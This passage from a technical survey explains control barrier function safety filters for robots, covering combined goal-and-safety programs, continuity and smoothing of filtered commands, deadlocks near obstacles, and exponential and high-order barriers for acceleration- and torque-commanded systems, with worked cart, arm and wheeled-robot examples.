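The program can also act as the controller itself, with no nominal command to follow. A control Lyapunov function V describes the goal. It is zero at the goal and positive elsewhere, and at every state some command makes it shrink at a required rate, V̇ ≤ −cV. By the comparison argument used for barriers, V then falls at least as fast as e^(−ct). The combined program in the survey by Ames and colleagues has the following form when the required rate is linear:

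minimise ½uᵀHu + pδ² subject to
L_f V + L_g V u ≤ −cV + δ and
L_f h + L_g h u ≥ −α(h).

The matrix H determines how heavily the program penalizes control effort. The slack variable δ lets the robot make less progress toward the goal than required, with a penalty set by p. Only the progress constraint has a slack variable, so the program relaxes only that constraint when it conflicts with the safety constraint.

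Suppose the speed-commanded cart should drive to the wall and stop there. Let V = d², c = 4 per second and H = 1. At a gap of 2 m, the goal constraint without slack requires at least 4 m/s, but the barrier with a gain of 1 permits at most 2 m/s, so no speed satisfies both. With slack and p = 1, the program returns 2 m/s and δ = 8. Without the barrier, it would return 3.88 m/s. If p is only 0.01, the cart drives at 0.97 m/s, about half the speed the barrier permits. A low penalty on slack therefore makes the controller sluggish even where the barrier does not restrict it, but no choice of p lets the cart exceed the barrier's limit.

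In the adaptive cruise controller from the 2017 paper by Ames and colleagues, V is the squared difference between the car's speed and the driver's set speed, and the barrier enforces the minimum gap to the car ahead. The objective penalises only the wheel force beyond what is needed to cancel drag, so holding a steady speed is not penalised. The controlled car falls below its set speed when the car ahead is slow and returns to that speed when the road clears. Ames and colleagues contrast this with an earlier method that produces no control law when the goal and the safety requirement conflict.

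### When the filtered command is continuous

For one barrier without command limits, the explicit formula shows when the filtered command is Lipschitz continuous, as the safety theorem requires. The maximum of zero and −a puts a kink in the command but no jump. Dividing by ‖L_g h‖² preserves Lipschitz continuity as long as L_g h is never zero, which is the key condition in a theorem in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016). The model, the gradient of h and the decay function must also be locally Lipschitz.

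Near the centre of the round obstacle, where L_g h vanishes, the filter can command very high speeds. Suppose a faulty position estimate places the planar robot inside the obstacle, 10 cm to the left of its centre. With a gain of 1, the filter commands the robot to move left at about 5 m/s. At 1 cm to the left of the centre, the commanded speed rises to about 50 m/s, and at 1 cm to the right, it is about 50 m/s in the opposite direction.

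The nominal controller has to be continuous too. *High-order Barrier Functions* (2021) proves a similar result for a nominal controller that is bounded and locally Lipschitz. A learned policy that switches abruptly between two plans does not meet this condition, and if both plans are safe, the filter passes the jump to the motors unchanged. At a fixed state, however, the filter never enlarges a jump, because projection onto a convex set cannot move two points further apart.

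For the combined program with a goal, the 2017 paper proves Lipschitz continuity under a similar condition on the barrier. The slack variable helps because it appears in the goal constraint but not in the barrier constraint, so the boundaries of the two constraints can never be parallel.

Command limits can destroy continuity even when the program always has a solution. Suppose neither component of the planar robot's velocity may exceed 1 m/s in either direction, and the barrier condition is

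u₁ + s·u₂ ≥ 1,

where s changes smoothly with the state. A barrier that demands full speed away from an approaching hazard could produce such a condition, with s as the slight tilt of the direction of escape. Let the nominal command be (0, −1). If s is −0.1, the nearest permitted command is (0.9, −1), and if s is 0, it is (1, −1). But for any small positive s, a negative u₂ would require u₁ to exceed its limit, and the nearest permitted command is (1, 0). The sideways speed jumps by 1 m/s as s passes zero.

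The jump occurs because the boundary of the barrier condition lies exactly along a command limit when s = 0. The 2017 paper notes that its continuity result does not extend to programs with command limits. *Advanced safety filter based on SOS Control Barrier and Lyapunov Functions* (2024) proves local Lipschitz continuity for programs with several constraints, assuming the rows of the binding constraints are linearly independent. That assumption fails in the example at s = 0, where the barrier condition and the limit on u₁ have the same row.

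### Smooth filters

A Lipschitz command may still have kinks. If the cart drives at 5 m/s with a gain of 1, its filter starts to act at a gap of 5 m, and the required deceleration jumps from zero to 5 m/s². This jump is a problem when another controller has to track or differentiate the filtered speed.

Cohen, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Smooth Safety Filters via the Implicit Function Theorem*, replace the kink with a curve. With b = ‖L_g h‖², the quadratic program adds λL_g hᵀ to the nominal command, where λ = max(0, −a/b). Two of their smooth replacements are

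softplus: λ = σ ln(1 + e^(−a/(bσ)))
half-Sontag: λ = (−a + √(a² + σb²)) / (2b)

Both are always larger than max(0, −a/b), so the barrier condition still holds, and both approach the program's solution as σ shrinks to zero. The half-Sontag formula is named after Eduardo Sontag's formula for stabilising controllers, whose safety version gives a λ twice as large. The table shows the cart's filtered speed for a request of 3 m/s, with a gain of 1 per second and σ = 0.5.

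| Gap | Quadratic program | Softplus | Half-Sontag | Sontag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 3.00 m/s | 2.99 m/s | 2.94 m/s | 2.88 m/s |
| 3 m | 3.00 m/s | 2.65 m/s | 2.65 m/s | 2.29 m/s |
| 2 m | 2.00 m/s | 1.94 m/s | 1.89 m/s | 0.78 m/s |
| 1 m | 1.00 m/s | 0.99 m/s | 0.94 m/s | −1.12 m/s |

Smoothing makes the filter slightly alter commands that were already safe. Sontag's full formula alters commands far more, because it at least doubles every necessary correction, however small σ is. At a gap of 1 m, it makes the cart back away.

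Correcting more than the minimum can also be useful. Cohen and colleagues multiply the half-Sontag λ by a factor ε of 1 or more, which makes every necessary correction at least ε times the smallest sufficient one. They simulated a Segway that had to stop before a wall. The filter modeled it as a speed-commanded cart, and a separate controller tracked the filtered speed while keeping the Segway upright. With moderate tracking gains, both the quadratic program and the smooth filters were safe. When the gain was too high, the quadratic program's kinked speed signal caused instability and a safety violation, while the smooth signal caused more oscillation but no violation. When the gain was too low, the quadratic program and the smooth filter with ε = 1 both failed, but the smooth filters with ε above 1 stayed safe. The formulas cover one barrier and no command limits, and the paper leaves multiple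 barriers and hardware tests to future work.

### Filtered barrier functions

Smoothing the program's output with a low-pass filter can break the barrier condition, because the smoothed command follows the output only gradually. If a person suddenly asks a cart 2 m from the wall to slow from 3 m/s to 2 m/s, the smoothed command stays above 2 m/s for a while.

*Safety-Critical Control with Guaranteed Lipschitz Continuity via Filtered Control Barrier Functions* (2025) therefore makes the smoothed command part of the state. In the simplest case, the motors receive u_f, which follows a new command ν according to u̇_f = (ν − u_f)/T, with time constant T. The program chooses ν, and its barriers depend on the current value of u_f, so the correction can begin before the robot needs it. If ν is bounded, u_f changes at a finite rate, so it cannot jump even when ν does. The command limits become additional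 barriers on u_f.

The paper's theorem guarantees that u_f is Lipschitz continuous in time and stays within the command limits if u_f starts within suitable bounds and a Lipschitz ν satisfying the constraints always exists. The designer still has to show that such a ν exists. The added state also means that the barrier function h must be differentiated once more before the command ν appears.

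## What the smallest change at each instant leaves out

Engineers often call the control barrier function filter minimally invasive. This is accurate for a single instant, but each command also determines the states the robot reaches later, and the filter does not optimize over those states. Making the smallest change at each instant may not minimize the change over the whole motion, and it can prevent the robot from ever finishing its task.

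### Optimal now but not over time

Krstic (2021), in *Inverse Optimal Safety Filters*, shows the difference with an example equivalent to the speed-commanded cart with a decay gain of 1 per second. The least-change filter limits the speed to min(u_nom, d). Krstic's alternative doubles every correction, which gives

u = min(u_nom, 2d − u_nom).

If the nominal command stays at 3 m/s, neither filter changes it until the gap shrinks to 3 m. At 2 m, the least-change filter allows 2 m/s, and the filter that doubles the correction allows 1 m/s. The cart with the least-change filter then creeps towards the wall forever, while the other cart settles 1.5 m away from it.

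Krstic proves that the doubled filter maximises the score

d(∞) + ∫ [min(d, u_nom) − (u − u_nom)² / (4 max(0, u_nom − d))] dt

over infinite time. The score rewards distance from the wall and charges for changing the command. The charge is infinite for changing a command that already meets the barrier condition. Close to the wall, the least-change filter cancels almost the whole 3 m/s and loses about 0.75 points per second for as long as the request lasts. The doubled filter, at rest at 1.5 m, gains 1.5 points per second for distance and pays 1.5 for the change, so it breaks even.

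This does not make the doubled filter better in general. Krstic starts with a control law and finds a score that the law optimises, an approach known as inverse optimality. Here, the score rewards distance from the wall for its own sake. An operator who wants the cart to follow requests as far as safety allows would choose a different score. Krstic accepts that the optimal filters are more conservative than the quadratic program.

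### Deadlock at an obstacle

Suppose a robot moving in two dimensions has the nominal command u_nom = goal − position, so it heads straight for its goal at a speed in m/s equal to the remaining distance in metres. An obstacle with a rounded front lies across its path. When the robot reaches the obstacle's edge, the nominal command points straight into the obstacle, so the filter cancels the whole command and the robot halts. If the goal is 4 m beyond that point, the filter changes the command by 4 m/s at every instant, indefinitely. A short detour would have let the robot resume its nominal command.

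A robot that arrives slightly off the line may still escape. Let R be the front's radius of curvature, L the distance from the halting point to the goal, and θ the robot's angle from the halting point, measured at the centre of curvature. On the edge, the filter leaves only the part of the command along the edge. The vector from the robot to the goal is the vector to the centre of curvature plus the vector from there to the goal. The vector to the centre is perpendicular to the edge and contributes nothing sideways. The remainder has length |L − R|, and its part along the edge gives

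R dθ/dt = (L − R) sin θ.

If L is greater than R, the angle grows and the robot slides round the obstacle. If R is greater than L, the angle shrinks and the halting point is a trap. The halting point is then closer to the goal than the neighbouring points on the edge, so every way out starts by moving away from the goal. For a goal 4 m away, small sideways displacements behave as follows.

| Radius of the front | Change in displacement | Result |
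|---|---|---|
| 1 m | grows at a rate of 3 per second | robot slides round |
| 4 m | none | robot stays where it touches |
| 6 m | shrinks at a rate of 0.33 per second | trap |
| flat | shrinks at a rate of 1 per second | trap |

If a robot touches a front of 1 m radius 1 mm off centre, it needs about 2.6 seconds to slide to where its path is clear. On a front of 6 m radius, a 10 cm displacement from the centre shrinks to 3.7 cm in three seconds. The obstacle with the 6 m front must be wide and shallow, because a full disc of that radius would contain the goal. A full disc never traps this robot, because any goal behind it is more than one diameter from the point where the robot halts.

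In *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020) proved a more general condition for speed-commanded robots using the combined program with a control Lyapunov function V. At a halt on the edge, ∇V = c∇h for some c ≥ 0. The halt attracts nearby paths if H_V − cH_h is positive definite, where H_V and H_h are the matrices of second derivatives of V and h. If V is half the squared distance to the goal and h = ½(‖p − p_c‖² − R²), where p_c is the centre of curvature, then both matrices are the identity and c = L/R, so the condition reduces to R > L.

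The paper's example shows that a disc can trap a robot if the level sets of V are not circles. The goal is at the origin, the disc has radius 1.5 and its centre at (0, 3), and V = 3x₁² + ½x₂². At the top of the disc, c is 4.5/1.5 = 3. The curvature of V along the edge is 6, which is greater than c, so the point attracts the robot. In simulation, even a robot that started at (4, 4), well away from the disc, failed to reach the goal. The example also shows that the theorem's condition is stronger than necessary. Perpendicular to the edge, H_V − cH_h is 1 − 3 = −2, but the barrier condition already controls motion in that direction.

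### Where a filtered robot can halt

For the plain filter, Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, locate every halt other than the goal. They assume a nominal controller that would reach the goal from any state if the filter were absent. With the unweighted cost, a state is an unwanted halt exactly when h = 0 and

f + g u_nom = −λ g L_g hᵀ for some λ > 0.

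For the filter to halt the robot, the nominal motion must directly oppose the filter's correction. Such a halt can occur only on the edge of the safe set. At a halt the filter is active, so ḣ = −α(h), and the robot is stationary, so ḣ = 0. Hence α(h) = 0, which means h = 0. The decay function α affects neither where the robot halts nor whether the halt is a trap. A higher gain only makes the robot reach the edge faster.

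For robots with a two-dimensional state, Mestres and colleagues also count the halts, assuming that each is either a trap or a saddle. A saddle is a halt that a few paths reach and almost all others move away from, like the one in front of the 1 m disc. Around a single bounded obstacle, saddles outnumber traps by one. For example, a wide shield with a 6 m front has a trap in the middle and a saddle at each rounded end. If the safe set is bounded and connected, there are as many saddles as traps.

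The combined program can also halt a robot in the interior of the safe set. Tan and Dimarogonas, in *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs*, derive the locations of all its halts from the explicit solution of the program. In the interior, a halt occurs where the drift exactly balances the weakened pull towards the goal:

f = pγ(V) g L_g Vᵀ.

Here γ(V) is the required rate of decrease of V, and the program's objective includes a penalty of ½pδ² on the slack δ. One of their examples is a robot with dynamics ẋ = x + u, whose drift carries it away from a goal at the origin. With V = ½‖x‖² and γ(V) = V, the robot stops on a ring of radius √(2/p) around the goal. The radius is 1 when p = 2 and 0.1 when p = 200, so a larger penalty brings the robot closer to the goal but never all the way there. Raising p does not always remove a stopping point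 on the edge of the safe set. The point remains for every p if ∇V and ∇h point the same way there and the drift does not increase h.

### Circling and unbounded motion

A filtered robot can also keep moving forever without reaching its goal. Mestres and colleagues prove that in two dimensions, a linear decay function with a high enough gain rules out limit cycles, closed paths that a system repeats forever. In three dimensions, they construct an example that has a limit cycle for every decay function. The obstacle is a ball of radius 1 centred 2 units from the goal. The nominal controller pulls the robot towards the line through the goal and the ball's centre six times as strongly as along that line, and moves it around the line at 1 rad/s. The limit cycle is a circle of radius 0.92 on the side of the ball away from the goal, and the robot completes it every 6.3 seconds.

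This cycle is unstable. The equations of motion on the ball show that a robot slightly outside the circle slides off. They also show that a robot slightly inside drifts to the point farthest from the goal and stops there, which is the practical danger.

Some robots keep h positive while another part of their state grows without limit. Suppose a speed-commanded cart balances a broom 1 m long, and a barrier keeps the cart's position s at or below 1 m, with h = 1 − s. Let z be the position of the broom's centre of mass plus its speed divided by ω, where ω is about 3.1 per second. For small tilts,

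ż = ω(z − s).

To stop the broom from falling forwards, the cart must drive under it until s exceeds z. If z is already greater than 1 m, the filter prevents this. The distance by which z exceeds 1 m then at least doubles every 0.22 seconds, and the broom falls even though the cart never violates its barrier condition.

The broom is an instance of a theorem by Mestres and colleagues on linear systems. They add that every linear system with fewer commands than state variables has some safe set in which no controller can keep all motions bounded. They also show that if the edge of the safe set is bounded and the decay function is linear, a high enough gain bounds every motion that starts in a chosen bounded region.

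In *When are safety filters safe?*, Choi, Tomlin and colleagues (2025) look for conditions that also cover safe sets with unbounded edges. They study the internal state, the part of the state that h and its successive time derivatives leave undetermined. In classical control theory, a system is minimum phase if its internal state settles while the controller holds an output at exactly zero. A barrier filter only keeps h from becoming negative, so the internal state may also receive a push, but only in one direction. The new condition requires that some non-negative push can bring the internal state to rest. Together with further requirements, such as high enough decay gains, this condition guarantees that the whole state stays bounded.

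The broom fails this test. Substituting s = 1 − h gives ż = ω(z − 1 + h), so a positive h only pushes z further beyond 1 m. Choi and colleagues conclude that designers must check the internal state as well as the barrier condition. Here, the barrier function would have to cover both the broom's balance and the cart's position.

### Remedies and their costs

No continuous controller can guide a robot to its goal from every starting point around a bounded obstacle in the plane. Some paths pass the obstacle on the left and others on the right, and a robot that starts in between passes on neither side. Tan and Dimarogonas cite Koditschek and Rimon's 1990 work for this topological obstruction. A continuous filter can therefore at best turn traps into saddle points, which hardly matter in practice because small disturbances push the robot off them.

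Tan and Dimarogonas remove the interior halts by penalising changes to a nominal controller that already makes V decrease, while keeping the soft goal constraint. Their program has a solution without further assumptions, and when the resulting command is locally Lipschitz, all nearby states converge to the goal. Limit cycles and halts on the edge can remain. For example, with a disc of radius 2 centred 4 units from the goal, a robot directly behind the disc still stops at its edge.

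Reis and colleagues rotate V around the goal as the robot approaches the obstacle, so that the robot does not halt on the edge. The program computes the rotation speed along with the command, and an extra constraint keeps ∇V and ∇h from lining up near the edge. Every robot in their simulations reached the goal. The method needs a command that can move the state in every direction and a V that is not round, since rotating a round function changes nothing. Tan and Dimarogonas object that the method assumes, without proving, that the enlarged program has a solution.

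Reis and Aguiar (2024), in *On the Stability of Undesirable Equilibria in the Quadratic Program Framework*, change the shape of V as well. They compute a V that creates no traps and blend it in where the original would create one. Their conditions cover quadratic V and h for linear systems and for systems without drift whose commands can move the state in every direction. They also describe an earlier remedy for the plain filter that perturbs the quadratic program's constraints. It frees the robot from some deadlocks, but if the deadlock is on the edge of the safe set, the robot may leave the set. All the plain filter's deadlocks occur on that edge when there is a single barrier and the nominal controller would otherwise reach the goal.

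Perturbing the nominal command is safer, because the filter still checks the result. Its effect on a trap may be small, however. Adding a constant speed w along the edge changes the sliding equation to

R dθ/dt = (L − R) sin θ + w.

On the 6 m front with the goal 4 m away, w = 1 m/s moves the point where the robot halts by only 30°, or 3.1 m along the edge. The robot escapes if the front ends before that point. If w is above 2 m/s and the push lasts long enough, the robot escapes however far the front extends.

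A designer can also choose a safe set that never conflicts with the nominal controller. Mestres and colleagues show that h = c − V creates no unwanted halts if V decreases along every nominal motion, because the filter then never has to act. For the robot with the 1 m disc and a V with circular level sets, this safe set could extend at most 2 m from the goal, where it would touch the disc, so it would exclude every starting point behind the obstacle.

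### Comparison with artificial potential fields

Artificial potential fields are an older way to steer robots around obstacles. The designer defines an attractive potential that is lowest at the goal and a repulsive potential that rises near obstacles. The robot moves down the slope of their sum, so the repulsion acts on it even when its nominal command is safe.

Suppose the speed-commanded cart has a nominal command of 3 m/s and the repulsion subtracts 2/d² from it, with d in metres. The resulting command satisfies the barrier condition ḣ ≥ −γh at every gap if γ is at least √2, or about 1.41 per second. A least-change filter with that gain never slows the cart more than the repulsion does.

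| Gap | Filter with gain √2 | Potential field |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 3.00 m/s | 2.92 m/s |
| 2 m | 2.83 m/s | 2.50 m/s |
| 1 m | 1.41 m/s | 1.00 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0.71 m/s | −5.00 m/s |

For speed-commanded robots, a potential field is a special case of the filter with a stricter bound on ḣ. Let the attraction provide u_nom, and let the repulsive potential depend only on h, so that the repulsion has the form r∇h with r > 0. Under the combined command u_nom + r∇h, the barrier function changes at the rate

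ḣ = ∇h·u_nom + r‖∇h‖².

Suppose the quadratic program requires ḣ to be at least its value under the potential field's command, instead of at least −α(h). The nominal command falls short of this bound by r‖∇h‖², so the closed-form projection adds exactly r∇h and returns the potential field's command. If the repulsion grows without limit at the edge of the safe set, the stricter bound is positive there, and the field keeps the robot inside.

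The reverse does not hold, because the filter's correction depends on the nominal command, while the potential field's repulsion depends only on position. If the cart is 0.5 m from the wall and backing away at 1 m/s, the filter doesn't change its velocity, but the potential field makes it back away at 9 m/s.

Potential fields are known for trapping robots in local minima, where attraction and repulsion cancel. With the rounded front, a field whose repulsion depends on the distance to the edge halts the robot some distance s in front of the obstacle. Both relevant lengths grow by s, so the sliding equation becomes

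(R + s) dθ/dt = (L − R) sin θ.

The halt is again a trap exactly when R > L. Replacing the field with a filter lets the robot move more freely near obstacles, but it still gets stuck in front of the same ones.

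## Barriers for robots commanded through acceleration or torque

Most of the filters so far chose a speed rather than an acceleration or a torque. For the acceleration-commanded cart with h = d, the derivative is ḣ = −v, so the barrier condition with decay gain γ becomes

−v ≥ −γd.

The command u does not appear in the condition, so the filter has nothing to adjust. If v is at most γd, every command satisfies the condition, and if v is greater, none does. Suppose the gain γ is 1 per second and the cart is 3 m from the wall, moving toward it at 3 m/s. The condition just holds, so the filter passes a command to accelerate toward the wall. An instant later, v exceeds γd and the filter's optimization problem has no solution.

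*Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree* (Xiao and Belta, 2019) describes the same failure for a car following another vehicle.

### Relative degree

The relative degree of h is the number of times one has to differentiate h in time before the command appears. With h = d, it is one for the speed-commanded cart and two for the acceleration-commanded cart, for which ḧ = −u. In general, if the relative degree is r, the r-th derivative is

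h⁽ʳ⁾ = L_f^r h + L_g L_f^(r−1) h · u,

where L_f^r means taking the rate of change along the drift r times. The factor that multiplies u is non-zero, and the corresponding factors in all lower derivatives are zero.

Relative degree depends on the barrier function as well as the robot. For the acceleration-commanded cart, the speed limit h = 5 − v has relative degree one, so its ordinary barrier condition can be imposed in the same program as a constraint on the gap.

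Some robots have higher relative degrees. Tariq and Akhtar (2026), in *Dual Path Following for an Aerial Manipulator Under State and Input Constraints*, model a quadrotor that carries a three-joint arm. The rotors push along only one axis of the body, so the aircraft has to tilt before it can accelerate sideways. A torque changes the rate of rotation, which then changes the tilt and with it the direction of the thrust. The torques therefore first appear in the fourth derivative of the position of the centre of mass, but in the second derivative of the arm's joint angles.

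### The exponential barrier

In 2016, Nguyen and Sreenath introduced the exponential barrier, which handles any relative degree. For relative degree two, the construction applies the barrier condition twice. The first level defines

ψ₁ = ḣ + p₁h

for some positive rate p₁. As long as ψ₁ ≥ 0, h satisfies an ordinary barrier condition with decay gain p₁ and cannot become negative. The filter cannot enforce ψ₁ ≥ 0 directly, because ψ₁ does not contain the command. But ψ₁ contains ḣ, so its derivative does contain the command, and the filter can treat ψ₁ as a barrier function in its own right. The second level requires ψ̇₁ + p₂ψ₁ ≥ 0, which expands to

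ḧ + (p₁ + p₂)ḣ + p₁p₂h ≥ 0.

This inequality is linear in u, so the filter remains a quadratic program.

If the inequality holds with equality, h moves like a mass on a spring with a damper. The solutions are combinations of e^(−p₁t) and e^(−p₂t), where −p₁ and −p₂ are the poles of the equation. The survey by Ames and colleagues requires the poles to be real and negative. A designer who picks the coefficients without checking the poles may get an oscillation. For example, the coefficients 2 and 5 give ḧ + 2ḣ + 5h ≥ 0, whose poles are −1 ± 2i. A cart that starts at rest 1 m from the wall and accelerates as hard as this inequality allows hits the wall after about one second at 0.8 m/s.

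For the cart with both rates equal to p, the inequality becomes

u ≤ p²d − 2pv.

With p = 1 per second, it gives the following limits.

| Gap | Speed | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 0 | 10 m/s² |
| 10 m | 5 m/s | 0 |
| 5 m | 5 m/s | −5 m/s² |
| 4 m | 1 m/s | 2 m/s² |
| 4 m | 3 m/s | −2 m/s² |
| 2 m | 1 m/s | 0 |
| 2 m | 2 m/s | −2 m/s² |

The inequality does not include the cart's braking limit, so at 5 m and 5 m/s it requires more deceleration than the cart's maximum of 2 m/s². It can also require more braking than necessary. At 4 m and 3 m/s, it requires full braking, although the cart could stop within 2.25 m.

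If a cart starts at rest 10 m from the wall and always accelerates as hard as the filter allows, its distance from the wall after t seconds is d = 10(1 + t)e^(−t) metres. It reaches its top speed of 3.7 m/s after one second and brakes hardest, at 1.35 m/s², after two. After four seconds it is 92 cm from the wall.

### The starting state

The two-level argument needs both h and ψ₁ to be zero or more at the start. For the cart, this means d ≥ 0 and

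v ≤ pd.

The second condition is the rule the speed-commanded cart's filter enforces with gain p. On the edge of this set, where v = pd, the exponential barrier requires braking at pv.

If the cart starts outside the set, it can hit the wall even if it satisfies the filter's inequality at every instant. Suppose p = 1 per second and the cart starts 1 m from the wall, moving towards it at 3 m/s, and can brake as hard as the filter requires. The required braking is initially 5 m/s². If the cart brakes exactly as hard as the inequality requires, the gap is (1 − 2t)e^(−t), and the cart hits the wall after half a second at 1.2 m/s. ψ₁ rises from −2 towards zero, but not fast enough to keep h from becoming negative. *High-order Barrier Functions* proves that its version of the construction makes the safe set asymptotically stable, but the cart may still pass through the wall on its way back to the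 set.

The designer can enlarge the set of permitted starting states by raising p₁, which must be at least −ḣ/h at the starting state. For the cart this is v/d, so the start at 1 m and 3 m/s requires p₁ to be at least 3 per second. If the two rates differ, p₁ should be the larger one, because swapping p₁ and p₂ changes the set but not the inequality.

In theory, a high enough rate allows the robot to start from any state with a positive gap. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The filter would need a rate of about 73 per second, which would require initial braking of about 3,300 m/s², more than 300 times the acceleration of gravity.

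### High-order barriers

Xiao and Belta generalised the exponential barrier in 2019 by allowing nonlinear decay functions. For relative degree m, their high-order barrier uses a chain of functions:

ψ₀ = h
ψᵢ = ψ̇ᵢ₋₁ + αᵢ(ψᵢ₋₁) for i = 1, …, m.

The command appears only in ψₘ, and the filter enforces ψₘ ≥ 0. Each αᵢ is a decay function that must be differentiable because later steps differentiate the functions that contain it. With linear decay functions, the chain is the exponential barrier.

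The proof works backwards along the chain. The inequality ψₘ ≥ 0 is a barrier condition for ψₘ₋₁, so if ψₘ₋₁ starts nonnegative, it stays nonnegative. The inequality ψₘ₋₁ ≥ 0 is then a barrier condition for ψₘ₋₂, and the argument repeats down to h. Any Lipschitz controller that satisfies ψₘ ≥ 0 therefore makes the intersection of the m sets ψ₀ ≥ 0, …, ψₘ₋₁ ≥ 0 forward invariant. As *High-Order Matrix Control Barrier Functions* (2026) points out, the guarantee covers only this intersection, not the whole set h ≥ 0.

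The extra conditions make the intersection smaller than the allowed set, which does not include these limits on motion. For relative degree two, ψ₁ ≥ 0 limits how fast the robot can approach the edge of the allowed set. For relative degree three, ψ₂ ≥ 0 also limits the robot's acceleration towards the edge, because the command can change the acceleration only gradually.

Xiao and Belta work out an example with quadratic functions at both levels. For the cart, α₁(r) = α₂(r) = r² gives

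u ≤ (d² − v)² − 2dv,

with v ≤ d² as the starting condition, in metres and seconds. At 2 m, the quadratic barrier permits starting speeds up to 4 m/s, twice as many as the exponential barrier with p = 1. At 0.5 m, it permits only 0.25 m/s, half as many. The freedom far from the wall has a price. On the edge at 2 m and 4 m/s, the quadratic barrier demands braking at 16 m/s².

Some starting states are outside the intersection for every choice of decay functions. *High-Order Control Barrier Functions* (Xiao and Belta, 2022) gives the case h = 0 and ḣ < 0, such as a cart that touches the wall while still moving towards it. Since α₁(0) = 0 for every choice of α₁, ψ₁ equals ḣ and is negative.

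### Joint limits and stepping stones

A joint limit on a torque-controlled robot arm is a typical barrier of relative degree two. Let q be the list of joint angles and τ the list of motor torques. The arm's equation of motion is

M(q)q̈ + c(q, q̇) = τ,

where M is the inertia matrix and c collects gravity and the forces that depend on speed. To keep joint i below its upper limit q_max, let h = q_max − qᵢ. Then ḣ = −q̇ᵢ and ḧ = −q̈ᵢ, and with both rates equal to p the constraint is

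[M⁻¹(τ − c)]ᵢ ≤ p²(q_max − qᵢ) − 2pq̇ᵢ.

The left-hand side is the joint's acceleration. It usually depends on all the torques, because a motor at one joint also accelerates the others. The filter may therefore protect a joint by changing the torque at a different one. M is always invertible, so the commanded torques always appear in this constraint.

Suppose the joint's limit is 2 rad, its angle is 1.6 rad, it moves towards the limit at 0.5 rad/s, and p is 2 per second. The right-hand side is 4 × 0.4 − 4 × 0.5 = −0.4, so the joint must slow down at 0.4 rad/s² or more. Suppose also that the other joints are locked, the moving part has an inertia of 0.5 kg·m², and holding it against gravity takes 6 N·m. The filter then allows a torque of at most 5.8 N·m.

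Tariq and Akhtar impose an upper and a lower limit of this kind on each of the three joints of their flying arm. The constraints in their program are 13 exponential barriers and 12 torque limits. In simulation, a conventional filter placed after the path-following controller let both the aircraft and the hand leave their prescribed paths. They therefore built the barriers into the controller and allowed it to change only the hand's speed along its path.

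Ames and colleagues apply exponential barriers to a two-legged robot that must land each step on a stepping stone. The foot needs to be over the stone only at landing, but a barrier must hold throughout the step. They therefore keep the moving foot inside a large circle and outside a smaller one, positioned so that the foot can only land on the stone. Both barriers depend on the foot's position, so their relative degree is two. In simulation, the robot walked across stones at varying distances without violating either constraint.

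### Wheeled robots that can only brake

A wheeled robot moves in the direction it is facing. If its commands are the speed v and the turning rate ω, its position p changes at the rate ve, where e is the unit vector along its heading. For a round obstacle of radius R centred at the origin, h = ‖p‖² − R² gives

ḣ = 2v p·e.

The speed appears in ḣ but the turning rate does not, so the filter can slow the robot but never steer it. If the robot is facing an obstacle of radius 1 m and is 2 m from its centre, a gain of 1 per second limits the speed to 0.75 m/s. The robot creeps up to the obstacle and stays there unless the nominal controller turns it.

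Xiao and Belta's 2022 paper uses the forward acceleration a as a command in place of the speed, which becomes part of the state. Now neither command appears in ḣ, and both appear in

ḧ = 2v² + 2(p·e)a + 2v(p·n)ω,

where n is the unit vector to the robot's left. The filter can use the steering, but how much depends on the heading. The table gives the size of each command's effect on ḧ for a robot 10 m from the obstacle's centre at 2 m/s.

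| Angle between heading and centre | Effect of 1 rad/s of steering | Effect of 1 m/s² of braking |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 20.0 |
| 1° | 0.7 | 20.0 |
| 10° | 6.9 | 19.7 |
| 45° | 28.3 | 14.1 |
| 90° | 40.0 | 0 |

When the robot heads straight for the obstacle's centre, turning slightly left or right makes no difference to how fast it approaches, so only braking helps. Xiao and Belta simulated this case with a robot, an obstacle and a destination on one line. The robot stopped in front of the obstacle. When they moved the destination sideways by a ten-millionth of a metre, the robot drove round the obstacle and arrived. This stopping point thus behaves like the saddle points described earlier.

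### States where the command loses its effect

The wheeled robot facing the obstacle can still brake. If every command's coefficient is zero at some state, however, the inequality depends only on the state and may fail even when the robot is in no danger.

Consider a one-joint arm 1 m long that swings in a vertical plane beneath a ceiling 0.5 m above its shoulder. The command u is the arm's angular acceleration. Let θ be its angle above the horizontal, ω its angular speed, and h = 0.5 − sin θ the distance from the hand to the ceiling. Then

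ḧ = ω² sin θ − u cos θ.

When the arm hangs straight down, cos θ is zero and the command has no effect on ḧ. There, h is 1.5, ḣ is 0 and ḧ is −ω², so with both rates equal to 1 per second, the exponential barrier requires −ω² + 1.5 ≥ 0. This condition fails if the arm swings faster than 1.22 rad/s, even though the hand is as far from the ceiling as it can be and the arm has plenty of room to stop.

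Near this position, the filter requires extreme accelerations. If the arm swings at 2 rad/s, it must speed up at 25 rad/s² when it is 5° short of the lowest point and brake at 33 rad/s² when it is 5° past that point. In this example, the designer can avoid the problem by expressing the ceiling as limits on the joint angle, because the command's coefficient is then constant.

*A model-free approach to control barrier functions for higher-order systems* (2026) gives a similar example in which the command's coefficient is the negative of a state variable. Where that variable is zero, the condition fails for every choice of decay functions, so the candidate function is not a high-order barrier.

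*High-order Barrier Functions* drops the requirement that the relative degree be the same at every state and proposes a control scheme that avoids singularities, where the command's coefficient in the constraint vanishes. Garg, Usevitch and colleagues (2023), in *Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions*, describe methods that adjust this coefficient during operation to prevent a loss of control. Tariq and Akhtar accept a vanishing coefficient in the constraint that keeps the arm away from postures where its joints cannot move the hand in every direction. At some postures this constraint depends only on the state, so the filter cannot enforce it. The invariance theorem still applies as long as the motion satisfies the constraint, but Tariq and Akhtar have to assume that the filter's optimization program still has a solution.

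### Noisy derivatives

A barrier of relative degree two needs the robot's speed as well as its position, and one of relative degree three also needs its acceleration. Errors grow quickly if the robot estimates these quantities from position measurements.

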